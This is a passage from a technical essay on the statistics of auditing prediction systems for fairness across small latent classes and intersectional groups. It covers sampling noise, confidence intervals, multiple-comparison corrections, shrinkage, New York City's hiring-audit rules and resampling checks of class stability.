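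$$\text{expected observed variance} = \text{true variance} + \text{average sampling variance}$$

In the six-class example the true variance is zero, so the whole of the observed spread is noise.

Lum and colleagues divided 5,000 simulated people into 5 to 150 groups of equal size. The bias grew with the number of groups, because each group became smaller. They warn that a system could appear to treat people less equally by language than by age only because there are more languages than age bands. Similarly, an auditor who moves from three classes to six should expect the largest gap to grow.

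Bootstrapping, a common way to get intervals for complicated statistics, doesn't solve this. The analyst repeatedly draws people at random from each group, with replacement, and recalculates the result. But noise has already spread out the observed rates, and the redrawing adds a second round of it. When Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups of 50 people with identical true performance, none of the 1,000 bootstrap intervals for the variance between groups contained the true value, zero. Subtracting the sampling variance once still left every interval too high, but subtracting both rounds of noise gave intervals that contained zero 99.7% of the time. They also tested a system that predicts income from American census data. Its sensitivity appeared to differ between racial groups and between age groups when they used the ordinary intervals, but the corrected intervals included zero.

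Intersections also show larger gaps than single attributes for a purely arithmetical reason. The error rate for women is a weighted average of the rates for Black women, white women and so on, so it lies between the highest and lowest of them. The largest gap between intersections can therefore never be smaller than the largest gap between the groups they divide, so finding a larger intersectional gap is not much of a discovery on its own.

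Audits with FairLogue, a toolkit for clinical prediction systems, show how hard such results are to interpret. *Evaluating Intersectional Fairness across Clinical Machine Learning Use Cases using Fairlogue* (Souligne and Subbian, 2026) rebuilt two published systems using American health records. The sensitivity of one, which predicts strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat, differed by 1.8 points between racial groups and 3.2 points between women and men, but by 9.4 points across the four combinations of race and gender. The test data contained 353 strokes. If these were spread evenly and the system correctly predicted half of them in every group, chance would produce an average gap of about 4 points between two groups and about 11 points between the best and worst of four. The increase from 3.2 to 9.4 is therefore roughly what you would expect from dividing the same patients into four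 groups instead of two.

The other system predicts bleeding in patients taking certain antidepressants, and only 667 of its 12,850 patients had bled. It also had larger sensitivity gaps at the intersections. For both systems, Souligne and Subbian estimated what each group's error rates would be if group membership were random. The intervals for these rates overlapped substantially, and the researchers concluded that the groups were not statistically distinct.

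That conclusion may be right, but whether intervals overlap is a poor test of it. For example, error rates of 10% and 18%, each with a margin of 5 points, have intervals that overlap between 13% and 15%. The margin for the difference is about 7 points, however, so the 8-point gap is significant. An auditor should calculate an interval for the gap itself. The intervals in these audits also describe a hypothetical situation and can't replace intervals for the error rates the auditor observed.

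In *FairLogue*, the paper that introduced the toolkit, Souligne and Subbian (2026) found that a system for predicting glaucoma surgery had much larger gaps, of 33 points in sensitivity and 15 in the false positive rate. A comparison with randomly assigned groups suggested that these gaps were consistent with chance, given the patients' other characteristics. They advised caution because race and gender were only weakly associated with the outcome. A result consistent with chance is a reason to collect more data before clearing the system, because a 33-point gap in sensitivity would be serious if it were real.

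### Intervals and tests for small counts

The margin of error given above is unreliable when counts are very small. If a system misses none of the 20 ill people in a class, the formula gives a margin of zero, as though the auditor had proved that the system never misses anyone. If it misses two, the interval runs from −3% to 23%, although a false negative rate cannot be negative. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, gives 0% to 16% in the first case and 3% to 30% in the second.

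A Bayesian interval is another option. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* uses the ordinary interval when a group and everyone outside it each have at least 30 people with each outcome, and a Bayesian interval otherwise. The Bayesian calculation starts with a flat prior, which treats all values of the underlying proportions as equally plausible before the analyst sees any data. It then simulates thousands of pairs of rates that fit the counts, takes the difference within each pair, and reports the middle 95% of the differences.

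The researchers tested this approach on gaps in how often people received a favourable decision. Using data on criminal defendants, they trained and audited a system on 20 random splits of the same records. For one small group, a rule that flagged any gap above 10 points found a violation in about half the splits, so the result depended on which records fell in the test set. The size-adaptive test found no violation in any split. In census data, it also detected a gap below 10 points in a large group, which the fixed rule did not flag.

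Even a good interval for each class doesn't account for the number of classes. To test the largest gap, the auditor can use a permutation test, which shuffles the class labels among the ill patients, recalculates the largest gap and repeats this thousands of times. The gap is measured between the best and worst classes in each shuffle, so the comparison includes the upward bias from selecting them. In the six-class example, only about 5% of shuffles would give a gap above 25 points, so the auditor could disregard a 16-point gap.

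An auditor who tests every class separately can correct for multiple comparisons. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so with six classes a result needs a p-value below 0.0083 instead of 0.05. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and controls the expected share of false alarms among the flagged gaps. The auditor sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.0083, the second with twice that, the third with three times that, and so on, then flags every result up to the largest p-value that meets its limit. If the six p-values were 0.004, 0.012, 0.030, 0.20, 0.45 and 0.80, Bonferroni would flag one class and Benjamini–Hochberg two.

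The less strict method suits an audit meant to decide where to look next, while an accusation of discrimination needs the stricter one. Both methods work only if the auditor counts every test. Six classes, two kinds of error and two thresholds make 24 tests, of which one or two would probably be significant at the 5% level by chance. Reporting only some of the tests can hide a gap or create a false one, and *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* urges auditors to publish every measure they tested.

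### Who has to prove what

In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Hsu and colleagues (2025) argue that verifying fairness in small groups is a moral problem as well as a statistical one. They set out what a solution should achieve, sketch a proposal using simple hypothesis testing, and evaluate it against those requirements.

A hypothesis test replaces a fixed limit, such as 10 points, with a standard of evidence that adjusts to the size of each class. But someone has to choose which hypothesis to presume true. Normally the presumption is that there is no gap, and the auditor reports a problem only if the data contradict it. This is harder to do in a smaller class, so a system can pass simply because it has few users of a certain kind.

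In a small class, an audit's conclusion can depend on what the auditor presumes. For example, a system might miss eight of the 40 ill patients in a class, or 20%, but only 12% of ill patients elsewhere. The Wilson interval for the class runs from about 10% to 35%. If the auditor presumed equal treatment, a test would find no significant gap. If the auditor instead presumed that the system was at least 10 points worse for this class and asked the operator to disprove it, the operator could not, because the data are also compatible with a miss rate of 22% or more.

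More data would settle whether a gap is real or due to chance. Until then, which of the two to presume depends on the consequences of each mistake. For a system that screens for cancer, it seems reasonable to make the operator show that the system works for everyone. If a finding would only lead staff to double-check some answers, either presumption might be acceptable. In both cases the auditor should publish the interval for the gap, because readers can't tell from "no significant gap" how large a gap the data allow.

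### How large a gap the audit could have found

An auditor can work out in advance whether a class is large enough to be worth testing. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true gap that a test would find significant with a stated probability, usually 80%. For two classes with $n$ ill patients each and false negative rates near $p$, it is roughly

$$(1.96 + 0.84)\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

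With 40 ill patients in each class and rates near 20%, the smallest gap the audit could reliably detect is 25 points. It would usually miss a true gap of 15 points. When it did detect one, the measured gap would probably be too large, because only exaggerated gaps would reach statistical significance. Detecting a 10-point gap reliably would take about 250 ill patients per class, or 2,500 people per class if one in ten is ill.

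Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, show how much this matters in an audit with many groups. They generated 12,000 artificial patients for each of 16 diseases and trained systems to predict who was ill. They compared error rates by 15 attributes, from race to food security, and by three pairs of attributes, measuring each gap as the largest difference between any two groups in either sensitivity or the false positive rate. They calculated the minimum detectable effect from the number of ill patients in each attribute's smallest group. The table gives averages over the 16 diseases for some of the attributes.

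| Attribute | Largest gap, in points | Ill patients in the smallest group | Minimum detectable effect, in points | Diseases with a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race and insurance combined | 70 | 3 | 102 | Not tested |
| Insurance | 51 | 39 | 29 | 16 |
| Race | 27 | 9 | 60 | 11 |
| Food security | 19 | 123 | 16 | 16 |
| Age | 11 | 30 | 33 | 0 |
| Sex | 3 | 149 | 15 | 0 |

The largest gap in the study was for race and insurance together, but its minimum detectable effect was 102 percentage points, which is more than the largest possible gap of 100. A false negative rate calculated from only three ill patients is not useful. The researchers had not planned significance tests for pairs of attributes, and they report those gaps only as descriptions.

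Group size also explains why race had a larger gap than food security but was significant for fewer diseases. The smallest racial group had nine ill patients on average, while the smallest food security group had 123. Age was not significant for any disease, but the minimum detectable effect was 33 points, so Roy and colleagues rightly refuse to treat this as evidence that the system was fair by age.

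They call an attribute underpowered if its observed gap is smaller than its minimum detectable effect, and 12 of the 15 single attributes met this definition. This seems to underestimate the tests' power, because seven of those 12 had significant gaps for all 16 diseases, which would be very unlikely if the tests were that weak. The formula for the minimum detectable effect uses only the ill patients in the smallest group, but the largest gap may be between two bigger groups, or in the false positive rate, which is calculated from many more people.

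The observed gap is also a doubtful yardstick because it is noisy and biased upwards. An auditor could instead decide before the audit what gap would justify action, perhaps 10 points, and list the classes in which the audit could not have detected a gap that large. Those classes would be reported as "unknown", whereas a table of p-values alone would make them appear to have passed.

If checking the system's answers is the most expensive step of the audit, the auditor can reduce the margin of error for a small class by choosing whom to check. Assigning people to classes requires only their indicators, so the auditor can classify all 10,000 users first. A random sample of 2,000 would contain about 132 of the 660 people assigned to class B. Checking 500 people from B and 1,500 from A keeps the total at 2,000 and cuts B's margin of error from 7.3 points to 3.8, while A's rises only from 1.4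 to 1.6. The auditor would then have to weight the two classes by their real sizes to estimate the overall error rate. The gain in precision is less predictable for false negative rates, because nobody knows in advance which of those people are ill.

### Shrinking extreme rates

Shrinkage corrects for luck by pulling each class's measured rate towards the overall rate, and it pulls hardest on the classes with the least data. If $r$ is the class's measured error rate, $\bar r$ the overall rate, $s$ the standard error of $r$ (its margin of error divided by 1.96) and $\tau$ the standard deviation of the true rates across classes, the shrunken rate is

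$$\bar r + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}\,(r - \bar r)$$

In the sample of 2,000, the overall error rate is 12%, and class B has a measured rate of 24.5% with a standard error of 3.7 points. Suppose true rates vary between classes with a standard deviation of 5 points. The fraction of class B's 12.5-point gap that remains after shrinkage is then 25 / (25 + 14), or 0.64, and the shrunken rate is 12 + 0.64 × 12.5, or about 20%. If the 24.5% came from only 40 people, the fraction would fall to 0.35 and the shrunken rate to about 16%.

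Over many classes, this method usually gives more accurate rates than the raw figures, but $\tau$ is hard to estimate. Lum and colleagues estimate the true variance by subtracting the average sampling variance from the observed variance, and set the result to zero if it is negative. If six classes had error rates with a standard deviation of 8 points and an average sampling variance of 39, the estimated true variance would be 64 − 39 = 25, so $\tau$ would be the 5 points used above. Two classes are far too few for this calculation, so in the running example $\tau$ would have to come from another source, such as earlier audits of similar systems.

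Even six classes can be too few to estimate $\tau$ reliably. If each class has 40 ill patients, the false negative rates are near 20%, and their true standard deviation across classes is 5 points, the estimate of $\tau$ is zero in about three audits out of ten. Every class then gets the overall rate, so the audit reports no gaps even though the classes differ.

Shrinkage can hide serious harm even when $\tau$ is right. Suppose the system errs on 40% of a class of 60 people, and the overall rate is again 12%. The shrunken rate for that class is about 23%. The formula is based on the assumption that true rates cluster around the average, which implies that most of the class's excess over 12% is due to chance. That assumption may hold for most classes, but the auditor is looking for the exception. In the running example, 24.5% is the true rate for the people assigned to B, so shrinking it to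 20% makes the estimate worse.

A sensible compromise is to publish the raw rate, its interval and the shrunken rate together. The shrunken rates are better for comparing many classes, though ranking by them tends to put large classes at the top. An auditor deciding whether a small class needs investigation should look at the upper end of the raw interval. Shrinking each group's rate towards a prediction based on its attributes, as some regressions across known intersections do, is less crude than shrinking every rate towards the same average.

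### Leaving small groups out

The simplest response to sampling error is to exclude small groups. FairLogue has an optional filter that does this, much as some analysts reject class solutions with small classes. New York City's rules for hiring systems include a similar exclusion.

The city's Local Law 144 bans employers from using an automated hiring tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. Under the *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), these audits compare either selection rates or the share of people with above-average scores, by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. They don't measure errors. The main result is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. The auditor may leave out the ratio for any category that makes up less than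 2% of the data, but must justify the exclusion and still publish the category's number of applicants and selection rate. DCWP's web page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* lists the rules as adopted and effective from 5 July 2023. The department plans to amend the chapter containing them by June 2027, according to its *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026).

The department's worked example has 2,571 applicants in 14 combinations of sex and ethnicity. The exclusion could apply to the three combinations with fewer than 52 people, which is less than 2% of the total. These are Native American or Alaska Native women, Native American or Alaska Native men, and Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander women. The 17 Native American or Alaska Native women have the lowest impact ratio in the table, 0.789. It is the only ratio below 0.8, which American regulators treat as a warning sign under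 the "four-fifths rule". If the auditor left this group out, the lowest remaining ratio would be 0.806, for Black men.

There is a statistical case for leaving out the ratio for the 17 Native American or Alaska Native women. The tool selected seven of them, and one more would have raised their ratio to about 0.90. The Wilson interval for their selection rate runs from 22% to 64%. But the combined category of Native American or Alaska Native applicants is also below 2%, so the auditor could leave out its ratio as well, and no ratio in the audit would then refer to this group.

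Like percentage limits on class size, the 2% limit ignores how much data a group has. A group of 1,900 in an audit of 100,000 applicants would fall below it, although the margin of error on its selection rate would be only about 2 points. In the department's second example, four of the 168 applicants (2.4%) are Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men, so the auditor must calculate their ratio. Three of the four scored above the median, which ties them with Hispanic men for the highest rate and makes them part of the benchmark for everyone else. Choosing the highest rate as the benchmark biases it upwards, which makes the other groups' ratios look worse than they are.

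The audits also leave out people whose sex or ethnicity the employer doesn't know. In the first example there are 250 of them, more than three times as many as in the three smallest combinations together. The published summary must include their number but doesn't have to include how often the tool selected them. Readers depend on employers to publish the figures. A state audit in December 2025 found the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

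Some fairness measures give small groups less weight without excluding them. Michael Kearns and colleagues proposed multiplying each gap by the group's share of the population. A 30-point gap affecting 3% of people then scores 0.9, slightly less than the score of 1 for a 2-point gap affecting half of them. This may be a fair measure of total harm, but Gohar and Cheng argue that it may not protect small groups that a system treats very badly. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* also found that no single cut-off on this score separated the groups with statistically significant gaps from the rest.

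An auditor using latent classes could make the disclosure that New York requires without excluding small classes. For every class, the audit would list the number of people, the number who are ill and the system's errors on them, and it would mark the rates that are too uncertain to interpret. If later audits of the same system assign people to classes by the same rule, the auditor can add the counts together. A class with 15 ill patients a year would then have 60 after four years.

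## Checking whether the classes and the gaps survive refitting

The margins of error for small classes assume that the classes are fixed. But the auditor estimated the classes from a sample, and another sample of the same size would have given somewhat different ones. A gap can therefore change when the auditor refits the latent class model, even if the audited system makes the same errors on the same people.

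### Merging, splitting and moving boundaries

Suppose an audit of 2,000 people finds a class of 100 with an error rate of 30%, a class of 300 with 12%, and a reference group of 1,600 with 10%. The gap between the smallest class and the reference group is 20 percentage points. If a refit merges the two smaller classes, the new class has 66 errors (30 + 36) among 400 people, which is 16.5%, and the gap falls to 6.5 points. The merge has the same effect as an auditor rejecting a small class, but it can happen without anyone deciding to do it.

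Splitting a class tends to make the largest gap bigger, because smaller classes have noisier error rates. If a class of 200 with a true error rate of 25% splits into two classes of 100 with the same true rate, their measured rates will differ by about 5 points on average. Sometimes the true rates of the two halves do differ, and then the split is an improvement. The auditor can't tell which has happened from a single solution.

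Class boundaries can also move while the number of classes stays the same. In the two-class example, uninsured renters who don't speak another language at home have a posterior probability of 0.53 for class B, so modal assignment puts all 270 of them in B. If a refit estimated B's share of the population at 8.8% instead of 10% and changed nothing else, that probability would drop just below 0.5 and all 270 would move to A, shrinking the group assigned to B from 660 people to 390. An error of that size can easily happen in a sample of 2,000, where the share would have a margin of error of 1.3 points even if the auditor knew everyone's true class. If errors depend on class alone, the gap changes only a little here, from 13.4 points to 15.8.

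### Noise within a solution and changes between solutions

Let $G$ be the measured gap and $C$ the class solution. The variance of the gap over repeated samples has two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(G) = \operatorname{E}[\operatorname{Var}(G \mid C)] + \operatorname{Var}(\operatorname{E}[G \mid C])$$

$\operatorname{E}[\operatorname{Var}(G \mid C)]$ is the noise in the gap when the classes stay the same, averaged over the possible class solutions. $\operatorname{Var}(\operatorname{E}[G \mid C])$ is the variation from changes in the classes. An ordinary confidence interval accounts only for the noise.

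Suppose the class of 100 stays separate in 70% of samples, with a gap of 20 points, and merges with the class of 300 in the other 30%, with a gap of 6.5. The changing classes contribute a variance of $0.7 \times 0.3 \times 13.5^2 \approx 38$. Noise contributes about 16, because the gap has a standard error of 4.6 points when the class is separate and 2 points when it is merged. The total variance is about 54, which gives a standard deviation of 7.4 points. An auditor whose sample kept the class separate would report a gap of 20 points, give or take 9, and would leave out the 70% of the variance that comes from the changing classes.

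The gaps in this example also form two groups, one around 20 points and the other around 6.5. Their average, 16, describes neither group, so the auditor should report both values and how often each occurs.

### A resampling check

Researchers who study life histories have the same problem, because they often sort people into types and then relate the types to other characteristics. Roth, Studer and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness assessment of regressions using cluster analysis typologies*, point out that sampling uncertainty affects both the types and the later analysis, and that researchers typically ignore it. Their remedy is to repeat the whole analysis on resampled data. An auditor can adapt it as follows:

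1. Draw 2,000 people at random, with replacement, from the 2,000 in the audit.
2. Refit the latent class model to them, using many random starts and the same settings as before.
3. Use the new class shares and profiles to assign all the original people to classes, including those whom the draw left out.
4. Match each original class with the new class that shares the most members with it.
5. Recalculate the gap for each matched class.
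6. Repeat this at least 100 times, and more often if the auditor wants a 95% range.

Step 3 is necessary because a resample contains only about 63% of the original people, and repeats fill the remaining places. Two resamples share only about 40% of the original people, according to *Estimating the Number of Clusters via Normalized Cluster Instability* (2016). The paper describes two ways to compare them, which are to use only the people they share or to use each fitted model to classify everyone. The second is easy with latent class analysis because the model gives the posterior probability of belonging to each class for any pattern of answers.

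If the auditor recalculates the gap on the original people, the system's errors on them stay the same, so all the variation comes from the classes. Adding the square of the ordinary standard error to the variance across refits then gives an approximate total variance. If the auditor recalculates the gap on the resampled people instead, the result includes variation from both the classes and the sampling of people, but the auditor can't tell how much each contributes.

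Matching is difficult when classes merge. *Cities cluster into growth regimes that propagate shocks* (2026) sorts 8,808 urban areas into 17 clusters. It pairs each original cluster with a different new one and reports that this sometimes fails for the smallest clusters. A one-to-one rule has to pair a class that has disappeared with some new class, even an unrelated one. Letting two original classes match the same new class reveals the merger. Roth and colleagues' method avoids matching by following people. It records the result for whichever cluster each person is assigned to, then averages over the members of the original cluster.

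The auditor should run the check first with the number of classes fixed, then let each refit choose its own number. With a fixed number, one class usually has to split when two others merge, so some of the instability comes from forcing the model to find, say, four classes. Letting each refit choose also captures uncertainty about the number of classes, but it requires a rule that a computer can apply to every resample, such as BIC, rather than a judgement that four classes were easier to interpret.

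Roth, in *R Tutorials*, applies the method to the paths of 712 young people from school to work. The original analysis grouped the paths into six clusters and estimated how having an unemployed father changed the probability of following each one. Three of the six associations were statistically significant. The table shows these associations in percentage points, with 95% intervals, before and after 50 resamples, with the number of clusters chosen anew in each. The last column gives an overlap score from a separate test with six clusters, where 1 means that a cluster always reappeared intact.

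| Cluster | Original estimate | After resampling | Overlap score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 9.3 (0.2 to 18.3) | 2.1 (−1.7 to 5.8) | 0.40 |
| Higher education | −8.0 (−13.1 to −2.9) | −8.0 (−13.5 to −2.5) | 0.94 |
| Unemployment | 6.4 (0.5 to 12.3) | 8.7 (−0.9 to 18.3) | 0.63 |

Only the association for the most stable cluster survived refitting. The training cluster had the largest original estimate and the lowest overlap score, and its members scattered into other clusters where a father's unemployment mattered less. Its narrower interval is not reassuring, because the new figure describes the various clusters those people ended up in.

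The automatic rule selected six clusters in only one of the 50 resamples, and nine or ten in 39. This exaggerates the instability, because the same rule would have selected ten clusters in the original data, where Roth had picked six partly for their level of detail. An auditor who chooses the number of classes by one rule and uses another in the resamples will have the same problem.

Resampling with replacement adds noise to the classes on top of the noise from the original sample, as it does to measured error rates, so the classes can look less stable than they are. Drawing random halves without replacement avoids including the same person more than once, but it leaves fewer people in each small class.

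Refitting with other settings tests how much the results depend on the analyst's choices. *Trajectories of late‐life job insecurity and labor force participation*, a study of cognitive decline, rebuilt its six clusters with different cut-offs, distance measures and periods, and re-estimated the associations with cognition for some of these versions. An auditor could similarly merge a rare category, drop an overlapping indicator or change how the model handles missing answers, and recalculate the gap each time.

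### Measuring whether a class comes back

The adjusted Rand index measures how well two class solutions agree overall. It looks at every pair of people and asks whether each solution puts the two in the same class. Let $N$ be the number of pairs, $P$ the number that share a class in the original solution, $Q$ the number that share one in the refit, and $S$ the number that share one in both. If the two solutions were unrelated, $S$ would be about $E = PQ/N$. The index is

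$$\text{ARI} = \frac{S - E}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q) - E}$$

It is 1 when the solutions are identical and about 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce.

The index can be high even if a small class disappears. Suppose an audit of 2,000 people finds classes of 1,200, 700 and 100, and a refit splits the smallest evenly between the other two. Of the 1,999,000 pairs, 969,000 share a class in the original solution, 1,061,500 in the refit and 966,500 in both. Chance would give about 514,600, so the index is

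$$\frac{966{,}500 - 514{,}600}{1{,}015{,}250 - 514{,}600} \approx 0.90$$

The class of 100 no longer exists after the refit, even though most readers would take 0.90 as excellent agreement. That class contributed only 4,950 pairs to the original solution, compared with 719,400 from the largest class. If it had the 30% error rate, the refit has lost the audit's main finding.

The Jaccard index avoids this by scoring each class separately. For an original class $A$ and a class $B$ in the refit, it is the number of people in both divided by the number in at least one:

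$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Each original class gets the score of its best match. In this example, the large classes score 1,200/1,250 = 0.96 and 700/750 = 0.93, and the smallest scores 50/800 = 0.06.

R Documentation's manual for *clusterboot*, a program that does this calculation, advises against trusting clusters that average below 0.6 over the resamples and calls those at 0.85 or above "highly stable". The manual and *latrend* (2024), which describes software for grouping people by repeated measurements, both recommend 100 resamples. *The effect of measurement error on clustering algorithms* (2020) and the study of cities both use a cut-off of 0.7. In the study of cities, 11 of the 17 clusters passed.

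These cut-offs are conventions, and an auditor should compare them with the change in the gap. In the merger at the start of this section, the class of 100 scores 100/400, or 0.25, and its gap falls by two thirds. When the boundary of class B moved, the score was 390/660, or 0.59, which also fails the test, but the gap rose by only 2.4 points. A class can also score high while its gap changes a lot. A class of 200 with 40 errors could lose 20 people and still score 0.90, but if the system had erred on all 20, the error rate would fall from 20% to 11%. The index measures only membership, so the audit also needs the spread of the gap.

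A single cut-off is also stricter for small classes. Two unrelated classes that each contain 60% of the sample would score about 0.43 by chance, while two that each contain 5% would score about 0.03. Sorgente and colleagues found that 54 of the 313 published analyses they reviewed kept a class with less than 5% of the sample in the final model.

*ERICA* (2026) instead tracks individual people across the refits, which shows who belongs to the stable core of a class. In latent class analysis, people with the same answers move between classes together, so the auditor only has to track answer patterns. In the two-class example, people who answer yes to all three questions would nearly always stay in B, while the 270 uninsured renters who don't speak another language at home would keep switching between the two classes. Reporting the error rate for each of these two groups is more informative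 than reporting an average score for the class.

High stability doesn't prove that the classes are natural groups. If people vary along a gradient of disadvantage, a large sample may produce the same "secure", "intermediate" and "precarious" classes in almost every refit. The *clusterboot* manual warns that inflexible methods can give clusters that are stable but not valid.

### Stability and the number of classes

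A survey of failed computer security projects shows how resampling can help choose the number of classes. Dube (2026), in *Why network segmentation projects fail*, asked 400 American practitioners to rate 12 possible causes of failure in projects to divide a company's network into separate zones, using a five-point scale. Dube chose four latent classes, with 201, 134, 34 and 31 people, then refitted models with three, four and five classes to 200 resamples.

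| Classes | Average adjusted Rand index | Resamples at 0.80 or above | Test against one class fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.637 | 15% | p < 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.655 | 9.5% | p < 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.592 | 0% | p < 0.01 |

Dube used a bootstrap likelihood ratio test to set the minimum number of classes and the stability of the solutions to set the maximum. The test rejected three classes in favour of four, and the five-class solution was the least stable, so there should be four classes.

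Combining them is sensible because the likelihood ratio test checks whether another class improves the fit, and resampling checks whether the analyst could find that class again. But the evidence for exactly four classes is weaker than it sounds. The likelihood ratio test also favoured five classes over four, so the case for stopping at four depends entirely on the index falling from 0.655 to 0.592, and there is no fixed rule that makes the first value acceptable and the second unacceptable. BIC favoured two classes, but the published values penalise the four-class model for 243 parameters, and it has 195 by the paper's own count. With 195, BIC would favour three classes.

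Dube suggests that the index is only moderate because some resamples contain too few members of the two small classes, but that can't easily explain an average of 0.655. If both small classes had merged into the large ones and nothing else had changed, the index would still have been between about 0.65 and 0.75, depending on where their members went. People probably also moved between the two large classes, which have similar profiles. Members of both tend to agree with all 12 causes, but one class agrees more strongly. The paper doesn't give a Jaccard index for each class, which an auditor would need to tell whether the small classes are quite stable or hardly ever reappear.

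Unstable classes can even reverse a finding. Jaki, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of sample size on the estimation of regression mixture models*, studied a related model that groups people by how strongly one variable predicts another. They simulated 500 datasets for each of several conditions, with 200 to 6,000 people per dataset, and also drew samples of different sizes from a real dataset. In the basic simulations, the predictor correlated with the outcome at 0.70 in one class and 0.20 in the other.

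In small samples, the software reached its best solution from more than one starting point in only about 70% of the datasets, even when the model had the correct number of classes. Jaki and colleagues also found that subsamples of the same real data sometimes gave very different results. In some cases the estimated effects were the opposite of the true ones, with no sign of a problem in the output. Most of their analyses needed 500 to 1,000 people.

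Those numbers don't transfer directly to an audit. The two classes in the basic simulations overlapped almost completely because they differed in the strength of a relationship and not in their average values. Latent classes with distinct profiles are easier to recover. The regression mixture also uses the outcome to form its classes, which an audit should avoid. But the finding that a wrong solution can look normal is a good reason to resample even when the fit statistics look fine.

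### Similar classes in a different sample

Resampling shows how much the classes vary between samples from one population, but not whether they would appear in another. Two English surveys, which used overlapping methods and shared some researchers, give an idea of how much can change from one population to another.

*A comparison of single and intersectional social identities associated with discrimination* found five classes among 7,546 people in a 2014 survey of England. *Barrier or stressor?* found seven in a smaller survey of two boroughs in south-east London, carried out between 2011 and 2013. Both studies compared how often people in each class used mental health services. The table pairs the classes by their profiles and gives each one's odds ratio relative to the most privileged White British class, adjusted for health and other differences. A ratio above 1 means more use of services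 than in that class.

| England, 2014 | Share of sample | Odds ratio | Nearest class in south-east London | Share of sample | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employed White British, more educated | 24% | 1 | White British, high status | 29% | 1 |
| Employed White British, less educated | 26% | 1.09 | Skilled, mostly UK-born, mixed ethnicity | 15% | 1.27 |
| Non-working migrants | 5% | 1.30 | Migrants, low status | 10% | 1.46 |
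| Employed migrants | 7% | 0.39 | Migrants, high status | 17% | 1.63 |
| Retired White British | 38% | 1.88 | White British, low status | 10% | 0.88 |
| | | | Economically inactive, mostly homeowners | 10% | 2.27 |
| | | | Students, mostly UK-born, mixed ethnicity | 10% | 1.83 |

Some of the structure reappeared, as both solutions have a privileged White British class and separate classes for migrants with and without work. The 2014 researchers also found almost identical classes when they analysed men and women separately, which is encouraging because no one was in both groups.

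The London survey did not reproduce the national result for working migrants. In the national survey, they used services much less than privileged White British people, with a 95% interval of 0.27 to 0.55 for the odds ratio. In London, the interval for the nearest class was 0.88 to 3.00. The intervals don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. But the two classes contain different people. In the London class, 69% had a degree and a third were Black African, while 52% of the national class had a degree. The surveys also defined service use differently and adjusted for different things. Someone who read only the class names would still have expected similar results.

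The retired class shows how a missing indicator can hide differences within a class. The London study recorded housing and income, and most of its retired people fell into two classes, one mainly in social housing and the other mainly homeowners. The homeowners' class used mental health services more than the reference class, with an interval of 1.11 to 4.64, while the social housing class showed no clear difference. The national model had no housing indicator and put most retired people in a single class. If the same division exists across England, the national class's odds ratio of 1.88 averages over two quite different groups.

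UK-born ethnic minorities are prominent in two London classes but have no class of their own in the national solution. The 2014 researchers acknowledge that the method may mask inequalities affecting less common groups, and their own data contain an example. When they looked at ethnicity directly, Black respondents had an odds ratio of 0.36 for using services compared with White British respondents. But there were only 197 Black respondents, spread over four classes and making up at most a sixth of any one, and no class showed their low use of services.

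An auditor should therefore be wary of using a class solution from a national survey to audit a system used in one city, even if the indicators are the same. Refitting the model to the system's own users takes little extra work, and comparing the two solutions shows which users change class.

### Choosing a solution after seeing its gaps

An auditor who sees the gaps before choosing a class solution can favour a particular result and is more likely to raise a false alarm. Suppose the system treats everyone alike, and the auditor fits five models, with two to six classes, and tests one gap in each at the 5% level. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 23%. The actual chance would be lower because the models are fitted to the same people, but it would still exceed 5%.

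Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, review this kind of problem, which statisticians call "double dipping": using the same data to choose a question and to answer it. In one simulation, they made a single candidate truly the best and computed a 90% interval for whichever candidate scored highest. When the highest scorer was the true best, the ordinary interval contained its real value 94% of the time. When another candidate had won by luck, the interval never did. A Bonferroni correction raised coverage for these lucky winners to 81%, still below the intended 90%. Similarly, an auditor who picks the wrong class as the worst one will probably also be too confident about how bad it is.

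The simplest remedy is to split the data. The auditor randomly divides the people into two halves and uses the first to try different indicators, compare numbers of classes and look at as many gaps as they like. They then write down one solution and one gap to test. Keeping that solution's class shares and profiles fixed, they assign the people in the second half to classes and measure the gap there once. Neufeld and colleagues note that this works even if the exploration was informal and unrecorded, because it didn't use the second half.

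Splitting the data leaves fewer people for testing the gap. In the audit of 2,000 people, the gap of 13.4 points had a margin of error of 7.5 points. With 1,000 people in the test half, about 66 of them assigned to class B, the margin grows to 10.6 points. A class of 100 would leave only 50 people for the test, and far fewer for estimating a false negative rate. Repeating the split until a gap becomes significant would bring back the problem that splitting was meant to solve.

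An auditor can keep some of this information because the classes don't depend on the system's errors. The auditor can fit every candidate solution to the indicators of all 2,000 people, use the errors in one half to choose between the solutions, and measure the gap in the other half. The gap is still measured on errors that weren't used to choose the solution, and the class profiles are more precise because they draw on everyone's indicators. But this method doesn't check whether the classes would reappear among new people. A full split does, if the auditor refits the model in the second half and compares the profiles.

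If the auditor fixed the indicators, the number of classes and the comparison before looking at any errors, they don't need to split the data for a valid test. The errors had no influence on the groups, so an ordinary test can treat the assigned groups as given. That test doesn't measure how the gap would change with a different class solution, so the auditor also needs the resampling check.

### Testing whether the classes themselves differ

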